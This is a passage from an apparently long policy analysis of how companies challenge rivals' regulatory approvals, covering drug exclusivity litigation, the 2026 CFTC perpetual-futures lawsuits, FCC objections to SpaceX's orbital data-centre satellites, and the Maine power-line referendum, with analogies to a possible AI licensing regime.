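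The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, ruled for Catalyst in *Catalyst Pharmaceuticals v. Becerra* (2021). The statute barred the FDA from approving a rival's version of a protected drug for the same "disease or condition", and children and adults had the same disease. The FDA therefore had to withdraw its final approval of Ruzurgi. Catalyst did not need to show that Ruzurgi was unsafe. The ruling left children without the only version of the drug approved for them at the time.

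Jazz Pharmaceuticals tried to use exclusivity against Avadel and lost. Jazz sells Xywav, a narcolepsy drug that patients take at bedtime and again a few hours later. In 2023 the FDA approved Avadel's Lumryz, a related drug that patients take only once a night. Jazz said its exclusivity should have blocked Lumryz. The FDA said Lumryz was "clinically superior" because it spared patients having to wake for a second dose, so it did not count as the same drug. The D.C. Circuit upheld the approval in June 2025.

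Safety enters that dispute indirectly. The FDA had found Xywav superior to Jazz's older drug because it contained much less sodium, which can be bad for the heart, so exclusivity can reward a safer product. But Jazz was suing to enforce that reward, and a court would have had to enforce it even against an equally safe rival drug.

Newcomers use the same rules against companies ahead of them. The first generic company to challenge a brand's patents can earn 180 days in which the FDA may not approve later generics. Actavis had that right for rifaximin, an antibiotic sold as Xifaxan, and had made a licensing deal with the brand's owner. Norwich Pharmaceuticals, which applied later, sued the FDA, arguing that Actavis had lost its 180 days by failing to get tentative approval within 30 months.

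The law excuses that failure if it "is caused by" a change in the FDA's requirements. *A Costly 180* (Dickos, Koblitz and Karst, 2026) explains that for years the FDA excused companies whenever such a change was one cause of the delay. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit told the agency to ask instead whether the company would have met the deadline without the change. Actavis may therefore lose its place at the front of the queue, but Norwich may not benefit quickly. In June the same court upheld the FDA's refusal to approve Norwich's generic until 2029, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms FDA Can Block Norwich's IBS Generic*.

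Norwich and Vanda each won part of a case in the same month by persuading judges to read an ordinary word, "caused" or "required", more strictly than the FDA did. The FDA's experience counted for little in either case. Dickos and colleagues expect more suits from companies blocked by a rival's 180-day exclusivity period. They also expect more work for the FDA, which will have to work out what would have happened if it had not changed its advice.

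### Did anyone find a safety fault?

In the five court cases described here, no challenger proved that an approved drug was dangerous, and only Vanda seriously argued it. Catalyst enforced its exclusivity, Vanda got the FDA to reconsider a label, and Norwich weakened another company's exclusivity. Bristol-Myers Squibb and Jazz lost. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how common each outcome is. But they fit the petition studies, in which brand companies directly challenged a drug's safety only 13% of the time.

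Real safety findings are harder to count among the petitions. The FDA granted ten petitions in full and 58 in part from fiscal 2008 to 2023, and a few of those, like Salix's, probably improved the tests. The FDA delayed at least 11 approvals because it thought public health required it. The 28-day case makes it doubtful that every delay led the agency to a real fault, but even if each had, that would be about one a year at most, in a system that approves around 800 of these products annually.

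AI companies might do better. The FDA has thousands of scientists and decades of practice in judging whether two pills are equivalent, so a competitor has little left to discover. A generic also copies a drug that doctors have used for years, so its likely faults are few and well known, whereas a new frontier model may have abilities nobody has yet tested for.

A brand company objecting to another brand company's new drug would be a closer match for a dispute between two AI developers. Carrier and Wander found only 12 such petitions in ten years, in which companies typically asked for more safety studies or for the enforcement of exclusivity. Carrier and Wander could find a clear ruling on eight, of which the FDA granted three, about twice the success rate of petitions against generics. Eight decisions are too few to prove much, and some may also have been about exclusivity.

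The drug record is more informative about what rivals do when the law gives them commercial rights to enforce. Hatch–Waxman lets a company object that a copy does not match its product, and exclusivity lets it object that the copy came too soon. Companies have had far more success with both arguments than with claims of danger. An AI licensing law would probably not give developers a period of exclusivity, and it would have no matching rule to enforce unless it let the regulator approve one model because it resembled another. Without either rule, rivals would have to rely on safety arguments, which drug companies have seldom made in court and which failed in Vanda's case.

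## Whether an approval stays in force during the suit: the 2026 futures cases

Teva kept its approval during the three and a half years Vanda spent challenging it. If Vanda had persuaded a judge to suspend the approval at the start, the lawsuit would have been worth far more to Vanda, even with the same final ruling. Two suits filed in 2026 over a new kind of futures contract show that early stage more closely, because the approved companies had barely started selling when their rivals sued.

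### How a perpetual contract works

An ordinary future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. Someone who agrees in October to buy bitcoin in December at $70,000 gains if bitcoin is worth more than that when the contract ends, and loses if it is worth less. The contract is settled at the market price on its last day, so its price has to match bitcoin's by then.

A perpetual contract has no last day, so the exchange needs another way to keep its price close to that of the underlying asset. The CFTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Listing of Perpetual Contracts* (2026) explains that the usual method is a "funding rate", a regular payment between buyers and sellers. If bitcoin costs $70,000 and the perpetual trades at $70,700, the buyers pay the sellers every few hours, which makes buying less attractive and pushes the perpetual's price back down. If the perpetual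 trades below bitcoin, the sellers pay the buyers.

The CFTC itself pointed out that this design gives anyone trying to manipulate the price many more chances than a cash-settled future does. A perpetual needs a reliable market price at every payment, while a cash-settled future needs one only on the day it ends.

Traders like perpetuals partly because they can make large bets with small deposits. *The CFTC Let Perpetual Futures Onto U.S. Stocks* (Gayed, 2026) reports that American perpetuals tied to shares require a deposit of around 15%. A trader can hold a $10,000 position with $1,500, and a 15% fall in the share price would wipe out the deposit. Someone who borrows to buy the actual shares has to put down half the price.

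Offshore exchanges introduced bitcoin perpetuals in 2016, and the contracts have become some of the most heavily traded in the crypto markets, according to Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts* (2026). American exchanges had mostly not offered them because nobody was sure which rules applied.

### Why it matters whether the contract is a future or a swap

The CFTC regulates both futures and swaps on bitcoin, but it regulates swaps more heavily. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) lists the required deposit among the main differences. A swap's deposit has to cover the losses that might build up over five days, while a future's only has to cover one day's. If price moves on different days are independent, the typical five-day move is √5, or about 2.2, times the typical one-day move, so a trader who needs a $1,000 deposit for a future might need about $2,200 for the same position as a swap.

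Swaps also carry heavier reporting duties, and firms whose swap dealing exceeds $8 billion must register as swap dealers. Dealing in bitcoin perpetuals no longer counts towards that threshold because the CFTC called them futures (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses How Digital-Asset Perpetual Contracts Came Onshore* (2026)).

Futures also have a tax advantage, because 60% of any gain is taxed at the lower long-term rate, however briefly the trader held the contract. At the top federal income tax rates, a trader who made $10,000 on a future in a week would owe $2,680, compared with $3,700 if the whole gain were taxed as short-term.

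Which agency regulates a perpetual on a company's shares also depends on whether it is a future or a swap. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, jointly regulate a future on a single stock, called a "security future". The SEC alone regulates a swap on a single stock, and ordinary investors can hardly buy one. If a stock perpetual is a swap, the CFTC had no power to allow it onto the market.

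### CME against the CFTC

In an order of May 29, 2026, the CFTC accepted Kalshi's argument that its bitcoin perpetual was a future. The agency reasoned that bitcoin trades constantly and in large amounts, so the funding payments would work properly and the price would be hard to manipulate. The order also covered similar perpetuals on other widely traded digital assets, and exchanges could list those contracts by certifying for themselves that they were lawful. CME's shares fell more than 8% over the next two trading days, and the company sued on June 18.

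CME's first claim is that the CFTC misread the Commodity Exchange Act. Since 2010 the Act's definition of a swap has covered contracts in which two sides exchange payments based on the value of a commodity and shift the risk of price changes between them, without either side acquiring the commodity. CME says a perpetual fits that description because of its funding payments, and cannot be a future because it has no settlement date.

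CME's second claim is that the CFTC reasoned badly. It says the agency copied Kalshi's arguments, relied on court decisions from before 2010 and never dealt with the definition that Congress wrote that year. It also says the agency didn't explain why it had changed its position. In five enforcement cases between 2020 and 2024, against BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin and two others, the CFTC had treated perpetuals as swaps. An agency may change its position, but courts expect it to acknowledge the change and explain it.

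If CME wins only on its second claim, the CFTC could approve the contract again with a better explanation. If it wins on the first, no one could sell these contracts as futures unless Congress changed the law. CME has asked the court to cancel the order and the accompanying policy statement, and to declare that Kalshi's contract and others like it are swaps.

CME has not asked the court to ban perpetuals. Kalshi could still list them as swaps, and Lowenstein Sandler suspects CME expects them to sell less well that way. This is the tactic of raising a rival's costs, although those costs include larger deposits and fuller reporting, which Congress imposed to make the market safer.

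A CFTC spokesperson called the suit "lawfare" by incumbents who feared competition. CME had some reason to think suing could work, because in November 2012 it sued the CFTC over a rule on reporting swap data and the agency backed down within the month.

This time the agency fought the case. In August the judge ruled that the agency could not withhold its records on the approval, which may help settle whether it did any analysis of its own. On September 2 the agency asked the court to dismiss the case, and CME had until October 2 to respond. The agency's main argument, The Block reported, is that CME has not shown any loss. CME's bitcoin and ether futures all traded more in June and August than in May, the month of the approval. CME is free to list a perpetual itself, and has said publicly that its customers are not asking for one. The agency added that a win would not help CME, since Kalshi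 would relist the contract as a swap.

The trading figures are weaker evidence than they look. CME's volume could have risen because crypto prices were volatile, and it might have risen further if Kalshi had stayed out. The figures make it harder for CME to argue that the approval has already hurt it, but a competitor can sue before it suffers losses.

The argument that CME lacks standing because it could sell the same product would, if courts accepted it, rule out too many suits. When an agency loosens a rule, the incumbent can usually take advantage of the looser rule too, so few companies would ever be able to challenge a lax decision. An AI developer could lose standing to complain that a rival had passed too easy a test, because it could take the same test itself.

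The agency's point about relisting is better. A court must be able to remedy the injury, and a ruling for CME would change little if Kalshi would sell nearly as many contracts under the heavier rules. But the agency must also argue that the differences between futures and swaps are too small to matter to CME, even though those differences are largely why the agency's approval was valuable to Kalshi.

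An industry group supporting the agency went further. According to Markets Media, it argued that the approval added no new competitor, because Kalshi has been a regulated exchange since 2020, and that CME's wish to stop a rival's innovation falls outside the zone of interests of a law meant to promote innovation and fair competition. The first argument would probably fail under McAdams, in which a trucking company could sue over new territory for a rival it already faced. The second could go either way. The Act names fair competition among exchanges as one of its aims, which gives CME a stronger basis than Envirocare had under the nuclear law, and CME says that Kalshi is competing unfairly.

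In June the TD Cowen analyst Jaret Seiberg thought CME had the upper hand and expected it to ask for an order halting the contracts (TFTC's *CME Sues CFTC Over Bitcoin Perps Approval, Injunction Expected* (2026)). Meanwhile, exchanges moved to offer more perpetuals. By August 11, Kalshi had filed to list them on other digital assets, and the exchange Bitnomial had launched them on nine. Coinbase's futures exchange had announced that it would turn some of its long-dated futures into perpetuals by deleting their expiry dates, which CFTC staff had said it could do.

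### Stock contracts that nobody voted on

The CFTC had been more cautious about perpetuals on anything other than digital assets. An exchange can normally either certify a new contract itself or ask the agency to approve it. In May the agency said that perpetuals on shares, metals or farm products raised "novel and complex questions" and should go through the approval process, and that the SEC should be involved in reviewing those on shares. In June the two agencies asked the public whether a perpetual on shares could count as a security future.

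Kalshi, Coinbase and Bitnomial each applied on September 18 to list perpetuals on the shares of individual companies. Under the CFTC's rules, an application counts as approved if the agency does not object within its review period, in this case 45 days. The period ended on November 2 without an objection. The next morning the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, announced that the contracts were security futures and could trade.

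This is a deemed approval, and it happened while Selig was the only sitting commissioner at the CFTC, where Congress created five seats. With more commissioners, somebody might have called for a vote or written a dissent, which challengers often use to build their case. Here a single official could let the contracts through by doing nothing. The staff may well have examined the applications closely during the 45 days, but a deemed approval comes without an order setting out what they found.

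In the 2016 electricity case, the D.C. Circuit held that it had nothing to review when prices took effect through a deadlock. Selig's announcement gave challengers more to contest because it stated the CFTC's legal position. The Capital Markets Alliance, whose members include the exchange operator Cboe, the trading firm Citadel Securities and the Healthy Markets Association, sued in New York on November 3, "almost immediately" after the agency signed off, according to Law360's *CFTC Sued As It Allows Single-Stock Perp Contracts Trading*. The alliance had sent the agency a comment letter on November 2, which some accounts give as the date of the suit.

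The alliance argued that the contracts were swaps that only the SEC could regulate, that the CFTC had never explained why it had stopped treating perpetuals as swaps, and that it had ignored the effect on investors and the stock market. The argument about the missing explanation is easier to make against a deemed approval than against an ordinary one, because an agency that approves by silence may have given few reasons it can defend in court.

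### Likely to win, but no halt

Judge Valerie Caproni ruled the same day on the alliance's request for an emergency order. She thought the alliance was likely to win, reasoning that a perpetual cannot be a security future because it does not provide for the sale of a stock at a future date. She also wrote that the CFTC's actions "seem to represent a major disruption to the equities market". But she refused to stop the trading, because the alliance's evidence of harm was "conjectural".

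Those findings are compatible, because disruption to the stock market is a public harm, while a plaintiff seeking an emergency order must show that it will itself suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. Lost sales often fail that test because money can make up for them. A company cannot recover lost profits from a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so some judges treat such losses as beyond repair, but the plaintiff must still show that they are coming soon. A prediction of losses may therefore be good enough to let a competitor sue but too vague to win an emergency order. The contracts had not yet started trading, so the alliance could hardly have had figures for its losses.

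A week later the alliance had the evidence it had lacked, because the refusal to stop the launch had allowed trading to begin. By then Kalshi had launched perpetuals on more than 50 companies' shares. Basis Desk's *CFTC Backs Equity Perps Amid Cboe and Citadel Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the alliance told the court these contracts had drawn about $375 million in trading in 24 hours and had taken business directly from the stock exchanges.

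The figure measures the value of the shares behind the contracts. At a 15% deposit, traders could have opened positions of that size with about $56 million. The figure also does not show where the business came from, since some traders may have moved from offshore exchanges or may never have bought the shares.

Caproni gave her view of the law before the CFTC filed its full defence on November 6. Much of that brief concerned the alliance and its members. Ledger Insights' *CFTC turns Cboe's own words against it in stock perpetuals lawsuit* (2026) describes a May 2025 letter in which Cboe told the agency that a contract with no expiry date, or a very distant one, is a future if it uses funding payments to follow the market price. Cboe also said that the exchange listing the contract should decide whether to call it a future or a swap. Eighteen months later, Cboe was part of a group arguing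 in court that a contract with no expiry date cannot be a future.

Cboe also designed its own bitcoin and ether futures, which last up to ten years and use a daily funding payment. The CFTC says it makes no sense to call a contract ending in 2035 a future but not one with no end date. The alliance can answer that the law requires a date, which the 2035 contract has.

The letter damages Cboe's credibility more than it damages the alliance's legal argument. Since *Loper Bright*, the judge has to find the best reading of the statute herself, and a company's earlier opinion does not change what Congress wrote. But the letter is useful to a regulator deciding how much to trust a rival's objections, because Cboe knows the subject as well as anyone, and its view of what a future is seems to have changed when its competitors started selling the product.

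The CFTC also called the alliance a "sham entity" set up to choose the court. The alliance's only identified officer is a lawyer whose office is two floors below its registered address, and its only recorded activities were the comment letter and the lawsuit. None of the three members is based in New York, so none could have sued there alone. Past rulings on futures in New York's federal courts also suit the plaintiffs best. Justice Jackson worried about the same tactic in the Reynolds case, where a cigarette maker could pick a court by finding a shop in its area to join the suit.

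Even if the charge is true, the case would not be sham litigation in the antitrust sense, because a suit that a federal judge expects to succeed is not baseless.

The SEC has taken the CFTC's side, according to Law360's *SEC, Platforms Back CFTC In Stock Perpetuals Challenge*. That is awkward for the alliance, whose main complaint is that the CFTC took over the SEC's jurisdiction. But two agencies cannot by agreement give one of them a power Congress withheld. The alliance's request for a preliminary injunction, which would halt trading until the case ends, was still pending on November 13.

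### What happens if the approvals fall

So far neither suit has kept a competitor out for long. Kalshi listed its bitcoin contract shortly after the approval and its stock contracts within a week of theirs. A company that sued only for delay would have been disappointed. The largest part of the expected gain from such a suit can come from an early halt, and one plaintiff here failed to get one even after persuading the judge on the law. Two cases are too few to estimate the odds, and Caproni could still grant the injunction.

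But the same facts look worse for customers. If the contracts are unlawful, people have been trading them since the first week under rules that never properly applied, and each month of trading makes the mistake more expensive to correct.

With ordinary futures, a court or an exchange could forbid new trades and let existing contracts run until they expire. Perpetuals never expire, so the exchange would have to pick a closing date, stop new positions and settle everyone at that day's price. Traders would be cashed out at a time they had not chosen, and a bitcoin owner who had sold perpetuals as insurance against a fall in price would need to find new insurance. For the contracts that Coinbase converted into perpetuals, it might be easier to restore the expiry dates.

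A judge might hesitate to cancel the approval, since disruption counts against cancellation under the *Allied-Signal* test. This gives the approved company a reason to grow quickly during the case. The test also considers how serious the agency's error was, which works against the company because acting without legal power is the most serious kind of error and a better explanation can't fix it. If Caproni's first impression is right, the stock contracts would be harder to save than Kalshi's bitcoin contract would be if the CFTC had only explained its decision badly.

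### The 1989 precedent

A court has undone this kind of approval before. In April 1989 the SEC let stock exchanges sell "index participations", which tracked the value of a basket of shares and had no expiry date, though holders could cash them in on certain days. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Chicago Board of Trade, both futures exchanges, challenged the approval, arguing that the products were futures, which the SEC had no power to approve. Trading began in May while the case was pending.

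In August 1989, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, agreed with the futures exchanges and set the approval aside in *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. SEC*. Index participations disappeared from the market. In 1993 the American Stock Exchange, which had sold one of them, launched a fund that held the actual shares and traded like a stock. It was the first American exchange-traded fund, and such funds became far bigger than index participations had been.

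The companies have since switched positions. In 1989 CME argued that a contract with no expiry date could be a future, and it now argues the opposite about bitcoin perpetuals. Cboe, then called the Chicago Board Options Exchange, lost its own version of the 1989 product because the court ruled that it was a future. Both sides in 2026 can use the 1989 opinion. The court described a future as a promise to trade at a fixed date, which helps the challengers, but it applied the label to a product with no end date, which helps the CFTC. The CFTC's point is weaker because holders of that product could cash out on set days. The ruling also came two decades before Congress defined a swap.

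In another case that year, *Board of Trade v. SEC* (1989), the same court gave the futures exchanges a much smaller victory than in the first, where they had removed a product for good. The SEC had registered a company to process trades for a new system dealing in options on government bonds. The court said that the SEC first had to decide whether the system was an exchange. The SEC decided that it was not and gave its reasons in writing, and the court upheld that decision in 1991.

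The court in the index participations case took about four months, so the market it closed was only three months old. The futures exchanges could take the SEC's order directly to an appeals court, whereas CME had to start in a district court. Three and a half months after CME sued, its answer to the agency's motion to dismiss was only just due. How much there is to unwind depends heavily on which court a challenger must start in.

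An AI model that ran only on its developer's computers could be easier to withdraw than a perpetual contract, because the developer could switch it off and refund its customers. If the developer had published the model's weights, a ruling a year later could not remove them from the machines of people who had downloaded them, whereas traders in a cancelled contract would end up with cash. Only the early decision on whether to suspend the licence could keep a downloadable model out of circulation.

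## Payments, retaliation and campaigns by proxy: the communications and electricity record

A company can profit from a challenge that never reaches a judge. Broadcasters used to pay objectors to withdraw, until the FCC wrote rules against it. Satellite operators and electricity generators have since obstructed their rivals with counter-objections, a referendum campaign and a refusal to replace a circuit breaker. Rules about payments would not have prevented any of this.

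### Buying off an objection

A petition to deny can delay a radio or television station's sale or licence renewal for months. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that listeners could oppose a renewal too, and stations soon began to negotiate with them. In 1969 KTAL, a television station in Texarkana, promised local Black organisations that it would change its programming and hiring, and they withdrew their petition. KTAL also agreed to repay about $15,000 that the United Church of Christ had spent helping them. The FCC refused to allow the payment, partly because it thought money might attract less sincere objectors, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 1972.

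Other challengers made far more. Until 1996, a company could apply for a station's frequency whenever the existing licence came up for renewal. In 1965, Fidelity Television applied for the frequency of KHJ, RKO General's Los Angeles station. When Disney bought KHJ for $324 million in the late 1980s, Fidelity got about a third of the money for withdrawing its application. Fidelity had a serious case, because the FCC had already taken a Boston station away from RKO for misconduct. But a company with a much weaker case could also ask for money, since the owner mostly wanted the dispute to end.

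Suppose a buyer loses $200,000 for every month that the sale of a station waits for FCC approval, and a petition to deny will add a year. The buyer would pay up to $2.4 million to have the petition withdrawn, even if the buyer was sure to win in the end. An objector who had spent $30,000 on a lawyer could make a large profit.

Under rules the FCC adopted in 1989 for renewals and in 1990 for most other broadcast applications, an objector who withdraws may receive no more than its "legitimate and prudent" expenses. It must give the FCC a copy of any written agreement and an itemised account of its costs, and swear that it will get nothing else. The limit covers favours as well as cash, and a companion rule forbids paying people not to file. The buyer in the example could repay the $30,000 but no more, so someone who filed only for the money would earn nothing.

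A competitor, by contrast, may want the delay itself. If a rival station gains $100,000 from every month the sale waits, it makes $1.2 million over the year without anyone paying it. Before the cap, the buyer could have offered it $1.5 million to withdraw, and both would have been better off. The cap makes that bargain unlawful, so the rival has no reason to withdraw. A rule against payoffs discourages people who object for money, but it can prolong a competitor's challenge.

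It is hard to say how many petitions the cap prevented, because decisions not to file aren't recorded. The FCC had also capped payments between competing applicants for new stations, but in 1993 the D.C. Circuit threw out the main test the agency used to choose between them, and many cases stalled. The FCC lifted the cap temporarily in 1995 so that applicants could settle, and in 1997 Congress made it do so again for 180 days. *Free Air Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 1997, arose from a contest in which applicants took money to withdraw.

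Congress ended most of this trade by removing the opportunity for it. A 1996 law stopped companies from applying for a rival's frequency at renewal, and the 1997 law sent most contests for new commercial stations to auction, where the winner pays the government.

The FCC could also act on an applicant's motive. It found that Garden State Broadcasting had applied for the licence of WWOR, a television station serving New York, to get a settlement, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding in 1993. But proving a motive took a long proceeding, while the cap requires only an affidavit and some receipts.

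### A million satellites

The closest a competitor challenge has come to frontier AI is a dispute over computing in space. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC to launch up to a million satellites that would work as solar-powered data centres. The comparison with a safety licence is loose, because the FCC was judging radio signals and orbits rather than what an AI model might do. But the companies involved are large, and all of them want to supply AI computing and need the FCC's permission.

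The FCC's notice (2026) set a March 6 deadline for objections. Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, petitioned the agency that day to deny the application. It argued that launching so many satellites would "take centuries", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon LEO Asks FCC to Deny SpaceX's Spaced-Based Data Center Proposal* (2026).

The claim is accurate at past launch rates. SpaceX had a little over 11,000 satellites in orbit by November 2026, about seven and a half years after its first large launch of satellites. At that average pace, a million would take more than 600 years. SpaceX launches much faster now than in 2019 and is building a far larger rocket, so it would take less time than that. Even so, the timetable the FCC eventually set allows two years for the last 500,000 satellites, which would require launching about 680 a day.

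Whether SpaceX's plan was realistic mattered to Amazon because the FCC sets deployment deadlines to stop companies from holding on to frequencies that others want (Smith 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Amazon's satellites also fly at around 600 kilometres, within the range of 500 to 2,000 kilometres that SpaceX had requested. A collision there could directly affect Amazon, which gives it stronger grounds for a challenge than Viasat had when the D.C. Circuit dismissed its fear of debris as too remote.

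Viasat and the American Astronomical Society also objected to SpaceX's application. Their concerns and Amazon's included interference, crowded orbits and debris, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon's Petition to Deny SpaceX Application* reported that ground-based wireless internet providers feared interference too. Astronomers don't sell computing, so they, at least, cannot have been objecting to protect sales.

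SpaceX replied on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), presenting the satellites as a way to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity".

### The chairman's reply

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, responded to Amazon in a public post quoted by Teslarati. He said Amazon was about to miss its own launch deadline by roughly 1,000 satellites and should worry about that instead of "filing petitions against companies that are putting thousands of satellites in orbit". The post was about Amazon's record, and a company that is late with its own satellites might still be right about whether a million satellites could safely share those orbits.

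Amazon had reason to take the remark seriously, because it had its own request before the agency. Its 2020 licence required it to have half of its planned network, 1,616 satellites, working by July 30, 2026. It expected to have about 700. Under the FCC's rules, a company that misses this deadline normally loses permission to launch the rest. On January 30, the same day as SpaceX's application, Amazon had asked for two more years or a waiver.

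SpaceX filed comments against that request on March 9, three days after Amazon's petition. The date was probably a deadline, since four other organisations filed comments on Amazon's request that day, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation. SpaceX also had an ordinary commercial reason to object, because it was then the only company selling broadband to American consumers from low orbit.

The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), an order of June 5, let Amazon keep its licence but imposed penalties. Satellite companies apply for some frequencies in rounds, and a company from a later round must either reach an agreement with the earlier ones or show that it won't interfere with them. Any satellite Amazon launches after July 30 temporarily loses its place in the earlier rounds. It regains that place when half the network is working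 or on March 30, 2028, whichever comes first. Amazon can bring that date forward by five months if it proves it has built the satellites and booked the rockets. Amazon also forfeits the bond it had pledged as a guarantee that it would meet the deadline.

SpaceX had wanted the FCC to move all of Amazon's unlaunched satellites into a new round. Its objection helped to shape the conditions, but the FCC did not grant that request. The FCC said that the temporary penalty "satisfies SpaceX's objections", and it rejected SpaceX's argument that letting Amazon keep its status would cause new interference or discourage newcomers. The FCC also wanted a second large network to compete with SpaceX's.

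### The same objections, sent back

SpaceX also answered Amazon's petition by writing to the FCC about Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Blue Origin had applied for up to 51,600 data centre satellites of its own, and SpaceX argued that Amazon's criticisms should apply to that application too, according to AllMind's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sends email to FCC*.

Amazon's objection about the time needed to launch a million satellites is much weaker against Blue Origin's plan, which is about a twentieth the size of SpaceX's. Its objection about missing technical details would apply to both plans if both applications left them out. Amazon and Blue Origin are separate companies, so Amazon could have been sincere in its petition and still had no say in Blue Origin's plans.

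The tactic can also help the regulator. A company that knows its arguments can be used against it, or against another company its founder owns, has some reason to make only arguments it would accept if they were applied to itself. The CFTC similarly used Cboe's old letter on perpetual contracts against it in court. But the regulator benefits only if it applies the same standard to both sides. If it treats the two objections as cancelling out, it approves both companies' satellites without anyone having examined the collision risk.

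In August SpaceX asked the FCC to block a satellite authorisation for Viasat, citing interference with its own network (SatNews, *SpaceX Petitions FCC to Block Viasat Satellite Authorization Over Starlink Interference Concerns*, 2026). By then each of the three companies had opposed another's application or was facing an objection from a company it had opposed.

### Does retaliation keep companies quiet?

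A company might not challenge a rival's licence for fear that the rival would object in return, just as a developer might stay quiet about a weakness that its own model shared. That fear would deter objections that exposed real dangers as well as baseless ones.

The threat of retaliation should weigh most on companies with many applications pending. An astronomical society has none and can speak freely. A frontier AI developer that needed several licences a year would always have something for a rival to attack, so the companies best able to spot a flaw in a rival's application would also risk the most by pointing it out.

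The satellite companies did not behave this way. Amazon filed its petition while its own request was pending, and Viasat objected to SpaceX again four years after losing to it in court. In this small group, retaliation seems to have led to more objections, perhaps because each company expected its rivals to object anyway and saw no point in holding back. The evidence is one-sided, though, because it leaves out the petitions that companies considered but decided not to file.

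A regulator's hostility might deter a company more than a rival's. Carr's agency would decide on every later request Amazon made, and a small company might have withdrawn its petition after a public rebuke. Amazon could not have known in March how the FCC would treat it, but nothing in the agency's later decisions suggests that it punished the company. The FCC granted the waiver in June. *Amazon Secures FCC Approval for Globalstar Acquisition* (Jewett, 2026) reports that it approved Amazon's purchase of the satellite operator on October 27.

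### The approval and the road to court

On November 25, the FCC approved part of SpaceX's application, with conditions. SpaceX may use radio only as a backup and in emergencies, because the satellites will communicate mainly by laser. It must coordinate with other operators on those frequencies and stop any signals that cause harmful interference until it fixes the problem. The satellites' highest orbits are at 1,002 kilometres, about half the maximum described in the February notice, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* (2026) adds that SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and taken out of service.

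Some of these conditions address the objectors' complaints, although the FCC might have imposed them anyway. It postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites in ways other than burning them up in the atmosphere. It did not act on the objections about the environment and astronomy, ruling that those effects were outside its jurisdiction. The other orbital data centre proposals, including Blue Origin's, were still pending when it approved SpaceX's.

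Twelve days later, opponents in the United States and abroad were still looking for ways to overturn the decision (Pultarova 2026, *Pollution and collision risks*). This suggests that nobody had yet sued. The order's reference number marks it as a staff decision, and the Communications Act requires objectors to ask the commissioners to review a staff decision before going to court. The Act sets no deadline for the commissioners' answer, and New World Radio spent four years at this stage. An advocacy group fighting a Fox station's licence in Philadelphia has asked the D.C. Circuit to force the full commission to act on its request, and the court has told the agency to respond, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

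Amazon might also struggle to show injury in court, because SpaceX doesn't need a single working satellite until November 2033 and a judge might think any lost business was too far off. The conditions on interference make that injury less likely too, so by answering part of Amazon's objection, the agency weakened the company's standing to sue over the rest. Astronomers could more easily show that the satellites would harm their work, but they would have to persuade a court that the FCC was wrong to treat astronomy as outside its responsibilities.

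### The power line in Maine

Electricity generators have taken disputes like these to voters. The New England Clean Energy Connect is a 145-mile power line in western Maine that carries up to 1,200 megawatts of hydroelectricity from Quebec, mainly for customers in Massachusetts. Avangrid, the parent company of Maine's largest utility, developed it. Several companies that own power plants in New England stood to lose revenue because a large new supply tends to lower the price every plant gets.

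NextEra's Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire generates roughly 10 million megawatt-hours a year. If the line cut the average wholesale price by $2 a megawatt-hour, a plant with that output would earn $20 million less every year. The $2 is invented, but a loss on that scale would explain why a generator might pay a lot just to delay the line.

NextEra first tried an ordinary competitor challenge. Maine's utility regulator approved the line in 2019, NextEra appealed, and the state's highest court upheld the approval in March 2020. Opponents then proposed a referendum to reverse the regulator's decision. The same court stopped it that August, holding that voters could not use a referendum to overturn an agency's ruling in a particular case.

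The opponents then proposed a general law that would ban large power lines in part of western Maine, including projects already under way. NextEra gave about $20 million to the campaign for it, and two other generating companies, Calpine and Vistra, gave several million more. Much of this went through a committee called Mainers for Local Power. Avangrid and Hydro-Québec, which would supply the electricity, spent more than twice as much opposing it. The two sides together spent over $90 million, a record for a Maine referendum.

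The ban passed in November 2021 with 59% of the vote, ten months after construction started. Avangrid stopped work. In August 2022 the state's highest court ruled that Maine could not apply the ban to the line if the company had already done substantial work in good faith, and in April 2023 a jury found that it had. Construction resumed that summer, and the line began commercial service in January 2026, about three years late and several hundred million dollars over its original budget.

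The generators eventually lost, but they kept a competitor out for around three years. It isn't clear how much of that delay was due to their spending. Many people in Maine objected to a new corridor through the forest, environmental groups also campaigned against it, and its supporters lost the vote despite spending more than its opponents. NextEra paid for more advertising, but the opposition already existed. A campaign by proxy probably works best where the proxy's supporters already agree with it.

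Maine requires campaign committees to report their donors, so anyone could find out who funded Mainers for Local Power. In 2023 voters also banned companies partly owned by foreign governments from spending money on referendums. They were reacting to Hydro-Québec, which belongs to the government of Quebec. The ban would not have affected NextEra, which is based in Florida. A federal judge blocked the law on free speech grounds before it took effect, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2025.

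Avangrid sued NextEra under antitrust law in November 2024, seeking about $350 million. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine probably protects NextEra's spending on the referendum, and also its appeal against the regulator unless that appeal was baseless. Avangrid has a better chance with its claims about NextEra's conduct at Seabrook, because NextEra was not asking the government for anything there.

### A circuit breaker at Seabrook

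A generator's circuit breaker cuts the plant off from the grid during a fault. The more power sources there are nearby, the more current can surge through the breaker, and engineers found that the new line could push the surge beyond what Seabrook's breaker could safely interrupt. The line could not run at full power until the breaker was replaced, which only NextEra could do, and only while the reactor was shut down.

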